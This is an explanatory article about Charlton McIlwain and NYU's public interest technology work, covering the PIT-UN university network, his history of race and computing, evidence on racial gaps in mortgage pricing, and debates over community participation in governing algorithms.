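# Charlton McIlwain and public interest technology at New York University and beyond

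## Who is Charlton McIlwain, and what is public interest technology?

Charlton McIlwain (born 1971) is an American scholar of race, media and politics. He is a professor at New York University (NYU) and one of its vice provosts, the senior administrators who work under the university's chief academic officer. He leads NYU's Alliance for Public Interest Technology, a university-wide group of faculty and staff launched in February 2020, and represents NYU in a national network of universities devoted to the same field.

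Public interest technology is the study, design, use and governance of technology to serve the public good, and the academic and professional field that has grown up around that work. The *Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN) Overview* (2020), from the Washington think tank New America, gives the definition that universities use when they apply to the network. Four professors, from Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford, wrote the definition with Tara McGuinness of New America. Their idea of "technology expertise" includes understanding the law, ethics and social effects of a technology as well as its engineering. By the public interest they mean the welfare of society rather than that of one person, group or company, and they admit that this is difficult to define. Restraining a harmful technology belongs to the field as much as building a useful one. According to New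 America's *Building Ethics in Public Interest Technology* (2022), the definition was meant to bring technology's critics together with people who want to use it for social good.

This makes the label very broad. Suppose a city buys software that ranks applicants for emergency housing. An engineer at the city's technology office tests it before staff start using it, a lawyer audits the rankings for unequal treatment of Black applicants, and a researcher at a housing charity interviews families ranked at the bottom. All three do public interest technology, though only the engineer writes code. In this field, a "technologist" is anyone who builds, studies, buys or regulates technology as part of their work. Siegel Family Endowment's *Public Interest Technology University Network* (2023), a profile by one of the field's funders, extends the label to social workers who help design technology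 for their clients. This breadth makes it easy to recruit people to the field, but it also makes its members hard to count.

### The model: public interest law

The founders took their plan from the history of American law. Louise Trubek's *Public Interest Law* (2011) describes how young lawyers, leaders of the bar and the Ford Foundation created a new institution in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the nonprofit law firm, paid for by "sources other than clients". Until then, clients or the government had normally paid for lawyers. Exceptions such as legal aid offices and the civil rights organization NAACP had much smaller budgets. Some of the new firms represented ethnic minorities, while others represented consumers or people worried about the environment, who were numerous but scattered.

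Ford put $500,000 into a study to justify the spending, and the study's argument was market failure. A thousand households downwind of a factory may together lose far more than a lawsuit would cost, but no single household loses enough to hire a lawyer, so nobody sues. Because lawyers take work that brings in fees, a kind of legal work that society would be willing to pay for doesn't get done. A foundation can fund that work by paying the lawyers' salaries.

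Ford also paid for training for these jobs, including clinics where law students worked on real cases and a council to promote that kind of teaching. The tax authorities helped by letting donors deduct their gifts to the firms. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Invents Advocacy Philanthropy*, which is hostile to the enterprise, reports a 1975 survey of 86 public interest law groups. They employed 589 salaried attorneys and had received $61 million in five years, more than half of it from Ford. Freedman Consulting's *Here to There* (2018), a memo that draws on research done for Ford, counts about 92 public interest law centers at the time of the early studies and over 1,000 by 2000. It is less clear how much of that growth Ford caused, since the memo also credits the momentum of the civil rights era and notes a rise in public funding.

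Freedman Consulting's memo is fairly candid that the plan may not transfer easily to technology. A lawyer has a degree and a recognized profession, while no standard test or association settles who is a technologist. Lawyers learn how government works as part of their training, but a software engineer may never deal with it. Public interest lawyers could also work at nonprofit law firms, which had very few equivalents in technology. The memo gives little support for its most important premise, that there are too few public interest technologists. It offers no figure for the shortage and says only that "many would argue" the market supplies too few. One story in Ford Foundation's *Public Interest Tech* makes the shortage believable but can't show how large it is. A computer scientist who ran a campus chapter of Amnesty International remembers expecting to spend the days coding and the evenings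 organizing, because no job seemed to combine the two.

Public interest technology also faces an old dispute from public interest law over who speaks for the public. As Trubek recounts, the legal scholar Richard Stewart called public interest lawyers self-appointed and unaccountable. Another critic, David Trubek, observed that clients who don't pay leave their lawyers free to pursue their own agendas. Conservative groups soon founded firms with the same name and tax status, so the term "public interest" no longer belonged to one political side. Technologists whose salaries come from foundations are open to the same objection. McIlwain's proposals for affected communities, the people subject to a system's decisions, can be read partly as a reply to it.

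### The university network

Ford had been funding parts of a career path for some years. Inside Philanthropy's *A Force for Good* records a 2015 grant of $3.39 million to the Mozilla Foundation for a fellowship program. In March 2019 Ford, the Hewlett Foundation and New America founded the Public Interest Technology University Network with 21 institutions that train technologists. The members listed in Ford Foundation's *Higher education, philanthropy and public policy sectors unite in new push* range from Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Howard University, a historically Black university, and Miami Dade College. New America managed the network. New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, cited public interest law as the precedent and said the country needs as many technologists as lawyers and economists working in the public interest.

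The founding members committed themselves to work in five areas:

- courses, and the faculty to teach them, that cross the line between technical and social subjects;
- practical experience for students, such as clinics, internships and fellowships;
- support for graduates who choose this work, since debt and lower pay can keep them out of it;
- resources and recognition for faculty who build the field;
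- data that would let the network judge whether any of this is effective.

Colleges did not have to take up all five of these promises. Friedman, in *Colleges Form Network to Support Public Interest Tech*, a trade press report from the time, wrote that each was asked to take up at least one. According to New America's 2020 overview, members could choose "some or all" of them. A university could therefore start a new course, share no data and still be a member, which makes results harder to measure.

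Andreen Soley, who directs the network of universities, told Siegel Family Endowment that faculty were already doing the work but kept running into rules they couldn't change. When two departments share a course, someone has to decide which of them gets the money for the students who enroll. Someone also has to decide whether a public interest project counts toward tenure. Those are questions for presidents and provosts, so the network went to them instead of just bringing together interested professors.

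NYU was one of fifteen institutions whose admission New America (2020) announced on February 24, 2020, bringing the total to 36, so it was not a founder. In its release on the launch of its Alliance, carried by Newswise, NYU says it will collaborate with "other charter institutions". This loosely implies that NYU was a charter member, but it does not appear on the 2019 list.

Each member university names a "designee" to lead the work on campus and deal with the network. In 2020 New America wanted someone who could work across departments and call on a small team. University liaisons were to meet the network's staff at least quarterly, report on progress and help run the annual gathering. The formal duties now look lighter. For 2026–27 PIT-UN requires designees to join two online town halls a year, new designees to attend an orientation session, and a university leader to sign a statement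 of commitment. Universities have filled the role at different levels. The University of Arizona, which joined in the same week as NYU, chose the head of its School of Information, according to *UArizona Joins Top Institutions Teaching Technology for Public Good*. NYU's designee is McIlwain, whose office already covers the whole university.

### McIlwain's path

McIlwain came to public interest technology from the social sciences, not engineering. Data & Society's *Charlton D. McIlwain* lists a bachelor's degree in family psychology from Oklahoma Baptist University, then a master's in human relations and a doctorate in communication from the University of Oklahoma. He joined NYU in 2001. His early research was on racial appeals in elections, which are campaign messages that play on voters' attitudes about race, sometimes without mentioning race. He and the political scientist Stephen Caliendo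 wrote *Race Appeal*, which Temple University Press published in 2011.

That work also applies to commerce, where an advertisement can single out a racial group without naming it. McIlwain has given expert testimony in two federal mortgage-discrimination cases. His research meanwhile turned to the internet. The Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies' *Charlton McIlwain* lists a 2016 study, with Deen Freelon and Meredith Clark, of how the Black Lives Matter movement used the internet. In later papers, McIlwain, Matthew Bui and Ho-Chun Herbert Chang look at advertisements for college scholarships in New York City and at what they call the infrastructure of algorithmic discrimination. McIlwain founded the Center, which combines the study of race with the study of digital technology.

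Oxford University Press published his best-known book, *Black Software*, in 2019. It is a history of the internet and racial justice from AfroNet, an early network of Black-run online bulletin boards, to Black Lives Matter. He draws on that history to argue that technologists should be trained differently.

McIlwain's administrative posts let him act on these interests. When NYU launched the Alliance, he was its co-chair and the university's vice provost for faculty engagement and development. He told EdScoop that the organizers had asked themselves how to create a structure in which people already doing this work could collaborate and prepare a diverse generation of students.

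His title has changed since then, and sources give different versions. NYU's *Pathway Programs Aim to Match an Increasingly Diverse Student Body* (2023) calls McIlwain vice provost for faculty development, pathways, and public interest technology. The current form, on NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology's *Contact Us* page and in NYU's *ECFI/MCFI Presenters*, is Vice Provost for Faculty Engagement, Pathways & Public Interest Technology. The biographies at the Center and at Data & Society still use the 2020 title. The change matters because the field is now part of the name of a senior university office, though the title doesn't indicate the office's budget or staff.

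Outside the university, McIlwain is also president of the board of directors of Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of data and automation.

### Four terms

Arguments about race and technology rely on a few easily confused terms. One is algorithmic bias, which is systematic error or unequal treatment of groups by an automated system. For example, a firm might use ten years of its own hiring decisions to train a program that sorts job applicants. If managers in those years passed over graduates of historically Black colleges, the program will probably learn to rank such graduates low, without anyone intending it.

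Removing race from the data, an obvious remedy, can leave much of the same information in other columns. Race-blind design means building a system without considering race or how the system's effects differ by race. A lender, for example, might delete the race column from its records and score applicants on their rent payments, location data and club memberships. Vanessa Perry, interviewed in George Washington University's *Closing America's Homeownership Gap*, warns that details like these can be correlated with race or neighborhood.

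A rule or system has a disparate impact when it affects groups unequally without mentioning them. One example is the refinancing loan at issue in *Jean Robert Saint-Jean et al. v. Emigrant Mortg. Co., Inc. et al* (2025), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Emigrant, a New York bank, offered the loan to homeowners with credit scores below 600 and a lot of equity in their homes. It did not check income or assets, and it raised the interest rate to 18% when a borrower fell behind. None of these terms refers to race, but the loan made up 23% of Emigrant's refinancing in areas where at most a tenth of residents were Black or Latino, and up to 45% where the share was above 80%.

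That gap could have come from differences in income or credit history, so a second analysis compared neighborhoods with similar creditworthiness, household income, homeownership and education. The number of these loans still rose with the share of Black and Latino residents.

As evidence of deliberate targeting, which lawyers call disparate treatment, the jury also heard that Emigrant had spent 76% of its advertising budget on four newspapers with Black and Hispanic readers. *Combating Predatory Lending in New York City*, by the homeowners' lawyers, Relman Colfax, calls the practice reverse redlining. It means pushing loans that are bound to fail into minority neighborhoods, whereas redlining denied loans to those neighborhoods. The appeals court upheld the verdict against Emigrant, with one judge dissenting, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026.

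Disparate impact is the less secure of the two legal theories. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported the homeowners, and its *Saint-Jean et al. v. Emigrant Mortgage Co. & Emigrant Bank* treats targeting people for harmful loans because of their race as plainly illegal. But the bureau has since proposed dropping disparate impact from its credit rules. NCRC, a fair-lending advocacy group, objected that Congress meant the doctrine to apply.

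An algorithmic audit examines an automated system's data, workings and results for errors or unequal effects. An auditor might send a lending program pairs of applications that are identical except for the neighborhood, then count how often the decisions differ. With access to past decisions, the auditor could instead compare similar borrowers, much as the analysts compared neighborhoods in the Emigrant case. Race-blind design makes this harder, because if the lender never recorded race, the auditor has to estimate it from names or addresses first.

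## Why does McIlwain want technologists trained differently?

McIlwain thinks American computing made a mistake in the 1960s, and that technologists who never learn about it will keep repeating it. He argued this in 2020 at EmTech MIT, a conference run by *MIT Technology Review*. Brown reported the talk for MIT's business school in *3 ways to make technology more equitable*.

### Two questions from the 1960s

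Roy Wilkins, a journalist who led the NAACP, was thinking about computers while they were still new. By McIlwain's account, Wilkins wanted Black people to have a stake in the computing revolution and hoped that computers could help the country look at race without prejudice. He asked how computing could serve racial equality. President Lyndon Johnson asked a new commission on law enforcement and justice how computing could help fight crime, and the commission called for automated criminal justice information systems. McIlwain sees predictive policing, facial recognition and risk scoring as descendants of those systems, and says technologists never seem to have taken up Wilkins's question.

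In *Of course technology perpetuates racism. It was designed that way* (2020), McIlwain follows one company through the same decade. Simulmatics, founded by the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, modeled voters for John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign and later worked on propaganda against the Vietcong. After the riots of 1967, Johnson set up the Kerner Commission to find their causes, and the commission called on Simulmatics for what the company described as a media study. Teams of three interviewed Black residents in places like barbershops and churches. They asked about news coverage, but also gathered information on how people had moved around the city and whom they had talked to. McIlwain believes political leaders wanted to identify and remove the people leading the protests.

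He concedes that Simulmatics did not achieve this directly. He claims that "this kind of information" helped create the criminal justice information systems, but he doesn't trace how in the article. It's easy to believe that Johnson's officials wanted computers for policing, but much harder to show that Wilkins's question would have produced different machines, because whoever pays for a system usually decides what it is for. McIlwain offers the claim about Wilkins's question as a guess, prefaced with "I dare say".

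He also gives two accounts of what the engineers were thinking. In *The Three Civil Rights–Era Leaders Who Warned of Computers and Racism*, on History News Network, he writes that many of them "seemed indifferent" to civil rights. In the abstract of *Computerize the Race Problem?* (2020), he writes that they "conspired" with government and industry to make activists the problem that computers would solve. Both may be true, if officials knew what they wanted and most engineers didn't ask. The difference matters for education because a course can help people who don't know what their system will do to Black residents, but can do much less about people who know and build it anyway.

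### What he asks of technologists

McIlwain's talk turned this history into three instructions:

- **Engage race.** Learn how discrimination has worked, and still works, in the field a system will serve.
- **Ask different questions.** Before building a tool, consider whether someone could use the same technology to reduce racial inequality.
- **Don't make people your problem.** Keep crime or disease separate from the groups that others associate with it. Otherwise a system meant to reduce crime becomes a system for watching Black people.

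He addressed these to engineers and data scientists, but also to policymakers, regulators and people who market or sell technology.

In his 2020 article, McIlwain applies the last instruction to contact tracing during the coronavirus pandemic. In his view, the country first treated the virus as the problem, but began to treat Black, Latino and Indigenous people as the threat after figures showed they were catching it at higher rates. He wondered how long it would be before police used the same tools on protesters. This was a prediction, and he does not report a case of such misuse.

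The instructions are also why he dislikes race-neutral technology. In *Black Participation in the Development of Digital Spaces* (2023), an interview for the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech program, he says people have long treated technology as having nothing to do with race. They assume that when a system harms people of color, the fix must also be technical, so they try to make the code less biased. McIlwain thinks this leaves the system's purpose unchanged. For example, if police use a face-matching program mainly in Black neighborhoods, they will still stop mainly Black residents even if the program is equally accurate for everyone.

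### How software can charge unequal rates without using race

McIlwain's main example at EmTech was mortgage lending. He said lenders adopted automated systems partly to avoid the bias of face-to-face decisions, but the systems charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more than white borrowers for the same loans. He blamed designers who maximized price and overlooked the history of housing and credit discrimination.

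An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A lender's software can offer a mortgage at 6% or 6.25%. The lender earns $2,000 on each loan at the lower rate and $3,000 at the higher rate. All the applicants are equally creditworthy, and the software knows their neighborhood but not their race.

| Invented figures | Northside, with many lenders | Southside, with few lenders |
|---|---|---|
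| Applicants | 10 Black, 90 white | 80 Black, 20 white |
| Profit if everyone is offered 6% | 100 accept: $200,000 | 100 accept: $200,000 |
| Profit if everyone is offered 6.25% | 50 accept: $150,000 | 80 accept: $240,000 |
| Offer the software chooses | 6% | 6.25% |

Northside applicants can easily go elsewhere, so the higher rate drives half of them away. Southside applicants have fewer choices, so most of them accept it. The average offer is about 6.22% for Black applicants and 6.05% for white applicants. If Southside has few lenders because banks once refused to do business there, the software makes money from the effects of redlining. Its designer may see only that Southside customers rarely shop around.

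### Do the mortgage studies support him?

McIlwain relied on an early version of a study by the Berkeley professor Robert Bartlett and three co-authors. The published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), tests for rate differences that credit risk can't justify. Lenders normally defend unequal rates by saying that riskier borrowers should pay more. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, guarantee them against default, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others, so lenders have little reason to charge for that risk. On both kinds of loan, Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly higher rates than white borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighborhoods with many minority residents. Bartlett and his co-authors estimate that the higher rates cost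 these borrowers over $450 million a year.

Its comparison of lenders gives McIlwain's argument less support. FinTech lenders, which rely heavily on online applications and software, had about the same gap as other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their gap was smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. So software did not remove the disparity, but it doesn't seem to have made it worse. The title of McIlwain's *AI Has Exacerbated Racial Bias in Housing* (2020) makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

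There is also a dispute about whether the interest rate is the right thing to measure. American borrowers can pay "discount points" up front to lower their rate, with each point costing 1% of the loan. They can also accept a higher rate in exchange for lender money toward closing costs. Two borrowers with different rates may therefore have had the same offer and chosen differently.

Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, tested this with nearly 970,000 FHA home purchase loans from 2014 and 2015. Black borrowers paid interest rates about 0.08 percentage points higher than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers about 0.10 higher. When the two Federal Reserve economists compared similar borrowers at the same lender, the gaps shrank to about 0.03 and 0.015 percentage points. They also matched some 158,000 of the loans to records of the points borrowers paid up front.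 Black borrowers had paid about $160 less in points than white borrowers on a $200,000 loan, and the trade-off between rates and points was virtually identical for Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. Bhutta and Hizmo's journal version (2021) kept these conclusions.

Bhutta and Hizmo also found that investors pay lenders more for higher-rate loans, and that lenders pass only part of the extra on to borrowers. Since Black borrowers more often took higher rates, lenders earned about $130 more from them on a typical $175,000 loan. This resembles the invented example on a much smaller scale, because everyone faces the same terms and nobody uses race, yet Black borrowers are still more profitable. Bhutta and Hizmo suspect that Black borrowers more often needed or preferred lower upfront costs, but they can't rule out that lenders steered them toward higher rates.

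Zhang and Willen (2021), in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, argue that the usual ways of adjusting for points can mislead. In the same data, Black and white borrowers with equal rates may have paid equal points, which looks fair, while Black borrowers may have higher rates than white borrowers who paid equal points, which looks unfair. Zhang and Willen instead asked whether the loans people took could have come from identical sets of offers, whatever the borrowers' tastes, using cases where one loan is better than another on both rate and points.

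In data from 2018 and 2019, Zhang and Willen found that Black and Hispanic borrowers got worse offers on conforming loans, the kind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy. Black borrowers would have accepted a rate at least 1.7 basis points higher to get white borrowers' offers, and Hispanic borrowers 1.5 higher. On a $200,000 balance, 1.7 basis points is $34 a year. Zhang and Willen found no such difference in FHA loans, so Bartlett and the Federal Reserve economists disagree partly because they studied different loans. The gap was concentrated among more creditworthy borrowers, which would fit lenders offering discounts more readily to white customers who negotiate. If that explains the gap, the pricing code may not be the main cause.

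A more recent study by Stephen Popick of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation used loan data from 2020. It found that Black borrowers paid $1,583 more than similar white borrowers on a $200,000 conventional purchase loan and $542 more on an FHA loan, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*. National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance* reports that Popick warned against reading such differences as proof of discrimination, because the data omit factors such as employment.

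The FHFA, the federal agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has the longest series. The series compares rates for similarly qualified borrowers in majority Black and Hispanic neighborhoods with those in majority white ones. The gap for home purchases peaked at 19 basis points in 2004 and averaged 8 from 2010 to 2021. It fell to 3 in 2022 and reversed in 2023, when borrowers in majority white neighborhoods paid 3 basis points more. The series leaves out discount points, and the 2023 reversal is only marginally significant. Still, anyone using McIlwain's example in a classroom now should mention that the rate gap had mostly closed by 2022.

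Access to mortgages may be a bigger problem than their cost. Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the US Mortgage Market*, find almost no racial difference in cost, but unequal access for otherwise identical borrowers, even with the same loan officer. With automated underwriting, in which software assesses the application, the gaps in access are smaller and the gaps in cost are slightly larger. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, attribute most of the difference in denials to measurable risk. Minority applicants tend to have lower credit scores and larger debts relative to their assets, so race-blind software approves them less often. But this doesn't explain why the scores differ, and McIlwain's history is probably most useful to a technologist for answering that question.

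### Would training change what people build?

An engineer at the invented lender who had studied redlining would probably think to compare offers by race and find a gap that others had missed. Closing it by offering 6% everywhere would cost the lender $40,000. The engineer could raise the problem, but a manager would decide whether to give up the money. When McIlwain interviewed Bartlett, the professor presumed that designers were unaware of the racial effect of "this single-minded focus on profitability". Education can address that lack of awareness, but it would not remove the focus on profit.

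McIlwain's best reply is that he wants regulators and policymakers to learn this history too. They can change which choice is profitable, for example by making an unexplained racial gap legally risky. The consumer bureau's plan to drop disparate impact would make that harder. In explaining why the rate gap closed, the FHFA cites stronger fair-lending enforcement, competition among lenders, more price-sensitive buyers, and voluntary efforts by lenders. Those voluntary efforts are hard to measure and could include better-informed staff.

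An experiment at Columbia University comes closer to testing the engineers themselves. For *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's math performance. They randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge, then checked 8.2 million predictions covering 20,000 people. According to VentureBeat, one group got a reminder about bias, and another got the reminder plus a short paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples.

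*Biased Programmers?* concludes that biased data caused most of the biased predictions. Engineers with better data produced less bias and spent more hours on their programs. This partly supports McIlwain's case, since someone who knows the history of a field is more likely to distrust its records and look for better ones. But it gives little reason to hope that good intentions will make up for bad data. The experiment can't settle whether a semester of history changes what graduates do at work, because a reminder is far less than a course and the engineers had no lender's profits to protect.

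The case for teaching people to test for race is stronger. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which Donald Bowen and three colleagues gave language models real loan applications but changed the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The researchers found this because they deliberately varied race, which a developer committed to race-blind design might never do.

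McIlwain's own research suggests that Black technologists were not held back by a lack of training. In Reimagining the Internet's *The Prehistory of Black Twitter with Charlton McIlwain*, he describes founders of Black internet businesses in the 1990s who had ideas, technical ability and in some cases degrees from elite universities. Ken Granderson, for example, had studied at MIT. But they lacked investors, and most eventually left the business. McIlwain says in the same interview that the fight against racism online is "not particularly technological", at least not first and foremost. That's a good argument for teaching technologists about society, but also for funding things other than teaching.

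### Can a tool of oppression serve justice?

In the 2023 interview, McIlwain said that technology "has been fundamentally a tool for oppression" and has never helped to perfect democracy. Three years earlier, at EmTech, he had asked whether people could design technology for racial equity and justice, and answered, "Yes, we can." He named the start-up Parity as a company already trying to do so.

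The two statements fit together if the first describes who has controlled technology so far and the second describes what other people could do with it. Taken literally, though, "never" is too strong by McIlwain's own account. He told Reimagining the Internet that Black Lives Matter couldn't have accomplished five years earlier what it did, because social media didn't yet let activists spread their message so widely. AfroNet, the network of bulletin boards described in *Black Software*, gave its members a community of their own. In 2023, his optimism came more from people than from machines, especially the technologists of color he had met, who knew what technology had done and still believed they could improve it.

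His later public statements seem to lean toward this hopeful side. In 2024 he gave a plenary talk, *Building A Technology Future for the Rest of Us*, to NARST, an association of science-education researchers. NARST's notice includes the title and his biography, but not what he wanted science teachers to do.

How teachers present the history could matter as much as whether they teach it. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about fairness in AI. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon the software for human review, even when the software reduced racial and gender disparities. Arguments that compared the software with existing practice had the opposite effect. A manager at a lender who learned only that technology is a tool of oppression might scrap automated underwriting. If Hurtado and Sakong's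 pattern is causal, more minority applicants would then lose their chance at a loan.

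## What role does McIlwain want affected communities to have in governing technology?

McIlwain's firmest demand is that someone find out how a system affects each racial group before it is widely used. He has been less specific about what people in those groups should be able to do with the findings. Both are evident in his testimony to Congress two months before the NYU Alliance began.

### The 2019 testimony

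On December 6, 2019, McIlwain testified before a House task force on artificial intelligence that was examining automation in finance. He spoke as a professor and researcher, not for NYU. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Robots on Wall Street* (2020), the official record, lists four other witnesses, all with ties to the financial industry. One of them, Cornell professor and investment officer Marcos Lopez de Prado, expected pay gaps between ethnic groups to narrow as technical skill came to matter more than connections.

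McIlwain was much less hopeful. In his written testimony, *Statement by Charlton McIlwain* (2019), he cited federal figures showing that Black workers held 4.4% of jobs in the securities business and Hispanic workers 2.9%. He thought groups with so few jobs in finance would be most at risk from automation, especially since they also held few jobs at the technology companies where new ones might appear.

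McIlwain based his remedy on the ideas of two civil rights leaders who had faced an earlier wave of automation. A. Philip Randolph, who led the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, a union of Black railroad workers, said nobody could stop the machines but shorter hours would spread the work. He calculated that a 40-hour week would create a thousand jobs for porters. Bayard Rustin wanted the country to plan for job losses instead of leaving them to the market. McIlwain drew on both men to propose retraining and recruitment by government, companies and universities. He leaves out the union fight with employers that Randolph's plan depended on, and he names no organization through which bank workers could bargain over automation.

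McIlwain's example of a system that went wrong was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state used to detect unemployment fraud. By his account, it falsely accused more than 34,000 residents, was wrong 85% of the time, and began penalties before any human had checked the accusations. He took these figures from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. If they describe the same cases, MiDAS made about 40,000 accusations, 85% of them false. McIlwain thought the likely cause was inaccurate and corrupt data.

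He asked for four things:

- systems open enough to audit, with the search for bias done before wide use;
- a person who checks what the system produces;
- an assessment of how it will affect each racial group;
- an end to relying on technical fixes alone, since discrimination can persist even when the software is fair and accurate.

These rules would probably have protected people in Michigan, but they are rules for technologists, researchers and regulators. McIlwain also wanted oversight from "non-governmental bodies," which could include community groups, though he didn't mention any.

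The second demand also depends on who does the checking. Styles and Rangel-Pacheco (2026), in *Bringing Communities into the Loop*, warn that keeping a human in the loop can still fail the most vulnerable people. A state employee reviewing a fraud accusation might notice that the file contains no evidence but might not know that the claim form confuses people with two part-time jobs, which claimants could have explained.

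### Four things "including communities" can mean

Suppose again that a city wants software to rank applicants for emergency housing. It could include the applicants in several ways:

- **Counting them.** The city compares the rankings of Black, Latino and white applicants, who may never hear about it.
- **Consulting them.** Officials ask applicants which questions on the form are confusing, then decide what to change.
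- **Designing with them.** Applicants work with the engineers and help decide what counts as urgent need.
- **Letting them refuse.** A board of applicants and tenants can stop the purchase or have the software switched off.

The earlier steps are still necessary when a board has more power. Without figures on who gets housed, a board with a veto would have little more than suspicions to base its vote on.

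McIlwain clearly supports counting in both his testimony and his later work. The advocacy group PolicyLink commissioned his *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2023), which sets out a way to audit digital advertising aimed at racial groups and measure its impact. According to PolicyLink's *Digital advertising*, he used consumer lending as his case. His support for the other three is harder to establish, and most of the evidence comes from projects he praised or helped to organize.

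### Parity and the experts

Parity, the start-up that McIlwain presented as a model in 2020, sold audits of algorithms. Brown reported that its platform used data supplied by communities that an algorithm might harm. The company also worked with experts from the NYU Alliance to develop the Algorithmic Advisory Alliance, a service through which those experts gave advice.

Parity's software left some room for consultation. The NYU Alliance for Public Interest Technology's *Northeast Big Data Hub 2020 Seed Fund* describes it as combining information from qualitative methods, which would include interviews, with statistical tests, so an auditor could have used what residents said as well as numbers about them.

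The same page describes a plan by the NYU Alliance, Parity and the engineers' association IEEE to hold three roundtables on government purchasing between November 2020 and March 2021. Mona Sloane, then at NYU, led the project. Purchasing is a sensible place to intervene because an agency can reject a system before it is used to accuse anyone of fraud. But the plan was to invite experts in data science, social science and governance, and it doesn't mention the people the systems would be used to judge.

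Parity soon changed hands. Its founder, Rumman Chowdhury, went on to direct an ethics team at Twitter, according to Just Tech's *Rumman Chowdhury*. By September 2021 Liz O'Sullivan was chief executive and had signed *Feedback on Draft NIST Special Publication 1270* (2021), the company's comments on a federal plan for managing bias in AI. Computer Weekly reported that Parity finished an audit of the recruitment company Beamery's hiring tools in November 2022. O'Sullivan later co-founded Vera, whose software blocks or edits the inputs and outputs of a company's AI models. AlleyWatch describes it as applying the customer's own policies. There is little public record of the Algorithmic Advisory Alliance.

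Beamery had approached Parity for the audit, which points to a weakness in the commercial model. The audited company is the client, so it can choose whether to have an audit at all, and job applicants can't commission one. Public interest law firms avoided a similar problem by having foundations pay for the work.

In his 2023 interview, McIlwain said he was also working with allied organizations on a larger race and technology network, in the United States and abroad. He hoped it would bring together computer scientists, sociologists and scholars of race, and make race and marginality central to technology policy.

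This could give affected communities some influence over design, especially when the scholars come from them. But a tenant who belongs to no university or organization would need someone else to speak for them. Richard Stewart's old complaint that public interest lawyers were self-appointed would apply here too.

### When consultation improves the count

The clearest case for consultation linked to the NYU Alliance appears in *Beyond Big Data*, an article the Alliance published in August 2025 on a method called FAIR2 by Francisca García-Cobián Richter, a researcher at the Mandel School of Social Work. The article was part of a series written to promote work in the field, so it is weaker evidence of McIlwain's views than his own testimony.

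FAIR is an existing set of rules for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Richter adds four steps for data about people. Researchers *frame* the data with what the community knows, *articulate* their assumptions, *identify* biases, and *report* back. Much of this happens in "data chats", where researchers show a small group figures about people like them and ask how the data came to look that way. Richter tells engineers that this will improve their data. Many of them say they aren't qualified to discuss ethics, but they accept that they should know how the numbers they use were produced.

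In one chat, Richter's team met seven people aged 18 to 26 who had used homeless services. The researchers served a meal and gave each person a $60 gift card for two hours and $50 for a later session. About 30% of the young people in the local data they discussed appeared in school records but not in the homeless-services database. The participants explained some of this gap, describing fights in shelters, the stigma of using them, and parents who hid homelessness from schools.

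That information changed a calculation. Researchers can estimate the size of a whole population, including people on neither of two lists, by multiplying the lengths of the lists and dividing by the number of people on both. This works if the lists are independent and everyone is equally likely to appear on a given list. It goes wrong if some people avoid officials, as these invented figures show:

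| Invented figures | Young people who use services | Young people who avoid officials | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number homeless | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| On the shelter list | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| On the school list | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| On both lists | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| Estimate | 100 | 100 | 138 |

Treating everyone as one group misses 62 people, most of whom avoid officials, but estimating each group separately includes them. Richter's team couldn't sort people by how much they trusted officials, so it made separate estimates by age, race and gender identity, which should reduce the error but not eliminate it.

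This matters for McIlwain's demand to measure effects by racial group. An audit of a housing program can only compare people in the program's records, and a group that avoids the program will look smaller than it is. An accurate count may therefore require talking to people first.

The seven participants also wanted shelter staff to refer people to counseling at intake, and they wanted separate areas for families and for people with mental health problems. Richter's team could change its estimates, but it couldn't order shelters to do any of this.

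### Participation without power

Sloane, who led the purchasing project and was a fellow of the NYU Alliance, wrote the best-known criticism of this kind of work, *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), with Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano. They argue that participation can be unpaid, symbolic or powerless, and warn of "participation-washing". For example, a company might hold a public meeting, ignore what it hears, and later cite the meeting as evidence that residents approved.

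FAIR2 answers part of this, because Richter's team paid people, went back to them with the results, and changed the analysis based on what they said. Supporters can fairly reply that this is more than symbolic, and that better data may help people who never attend a meeting. But the objection about power still holds, because an agency could accept the improved estimate without changing how it runs its shelters.

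Some people in the field want to go further. In *A Case for Critical Public Interest Technologists*, Nkonde (2019) argues that the field should challenge the unequal power that lets institutions turn technology against vulnerable groups. Of the two technologists she profiles, Alisa Valentin, who worked on rural broadband, wants conversations with all kinds of communities and policies that reflect them. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student, wants people to decide, without the state, on the technology they are subject to, and wants systems to connect people only with their consent.

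Like Nkonde, McIlwain says that technology has helped powerful people keep their power, but his proposed solutions look more like Valentin's. Keyes's approach would leave little room for the technologists whom the university network hopes to train for government.

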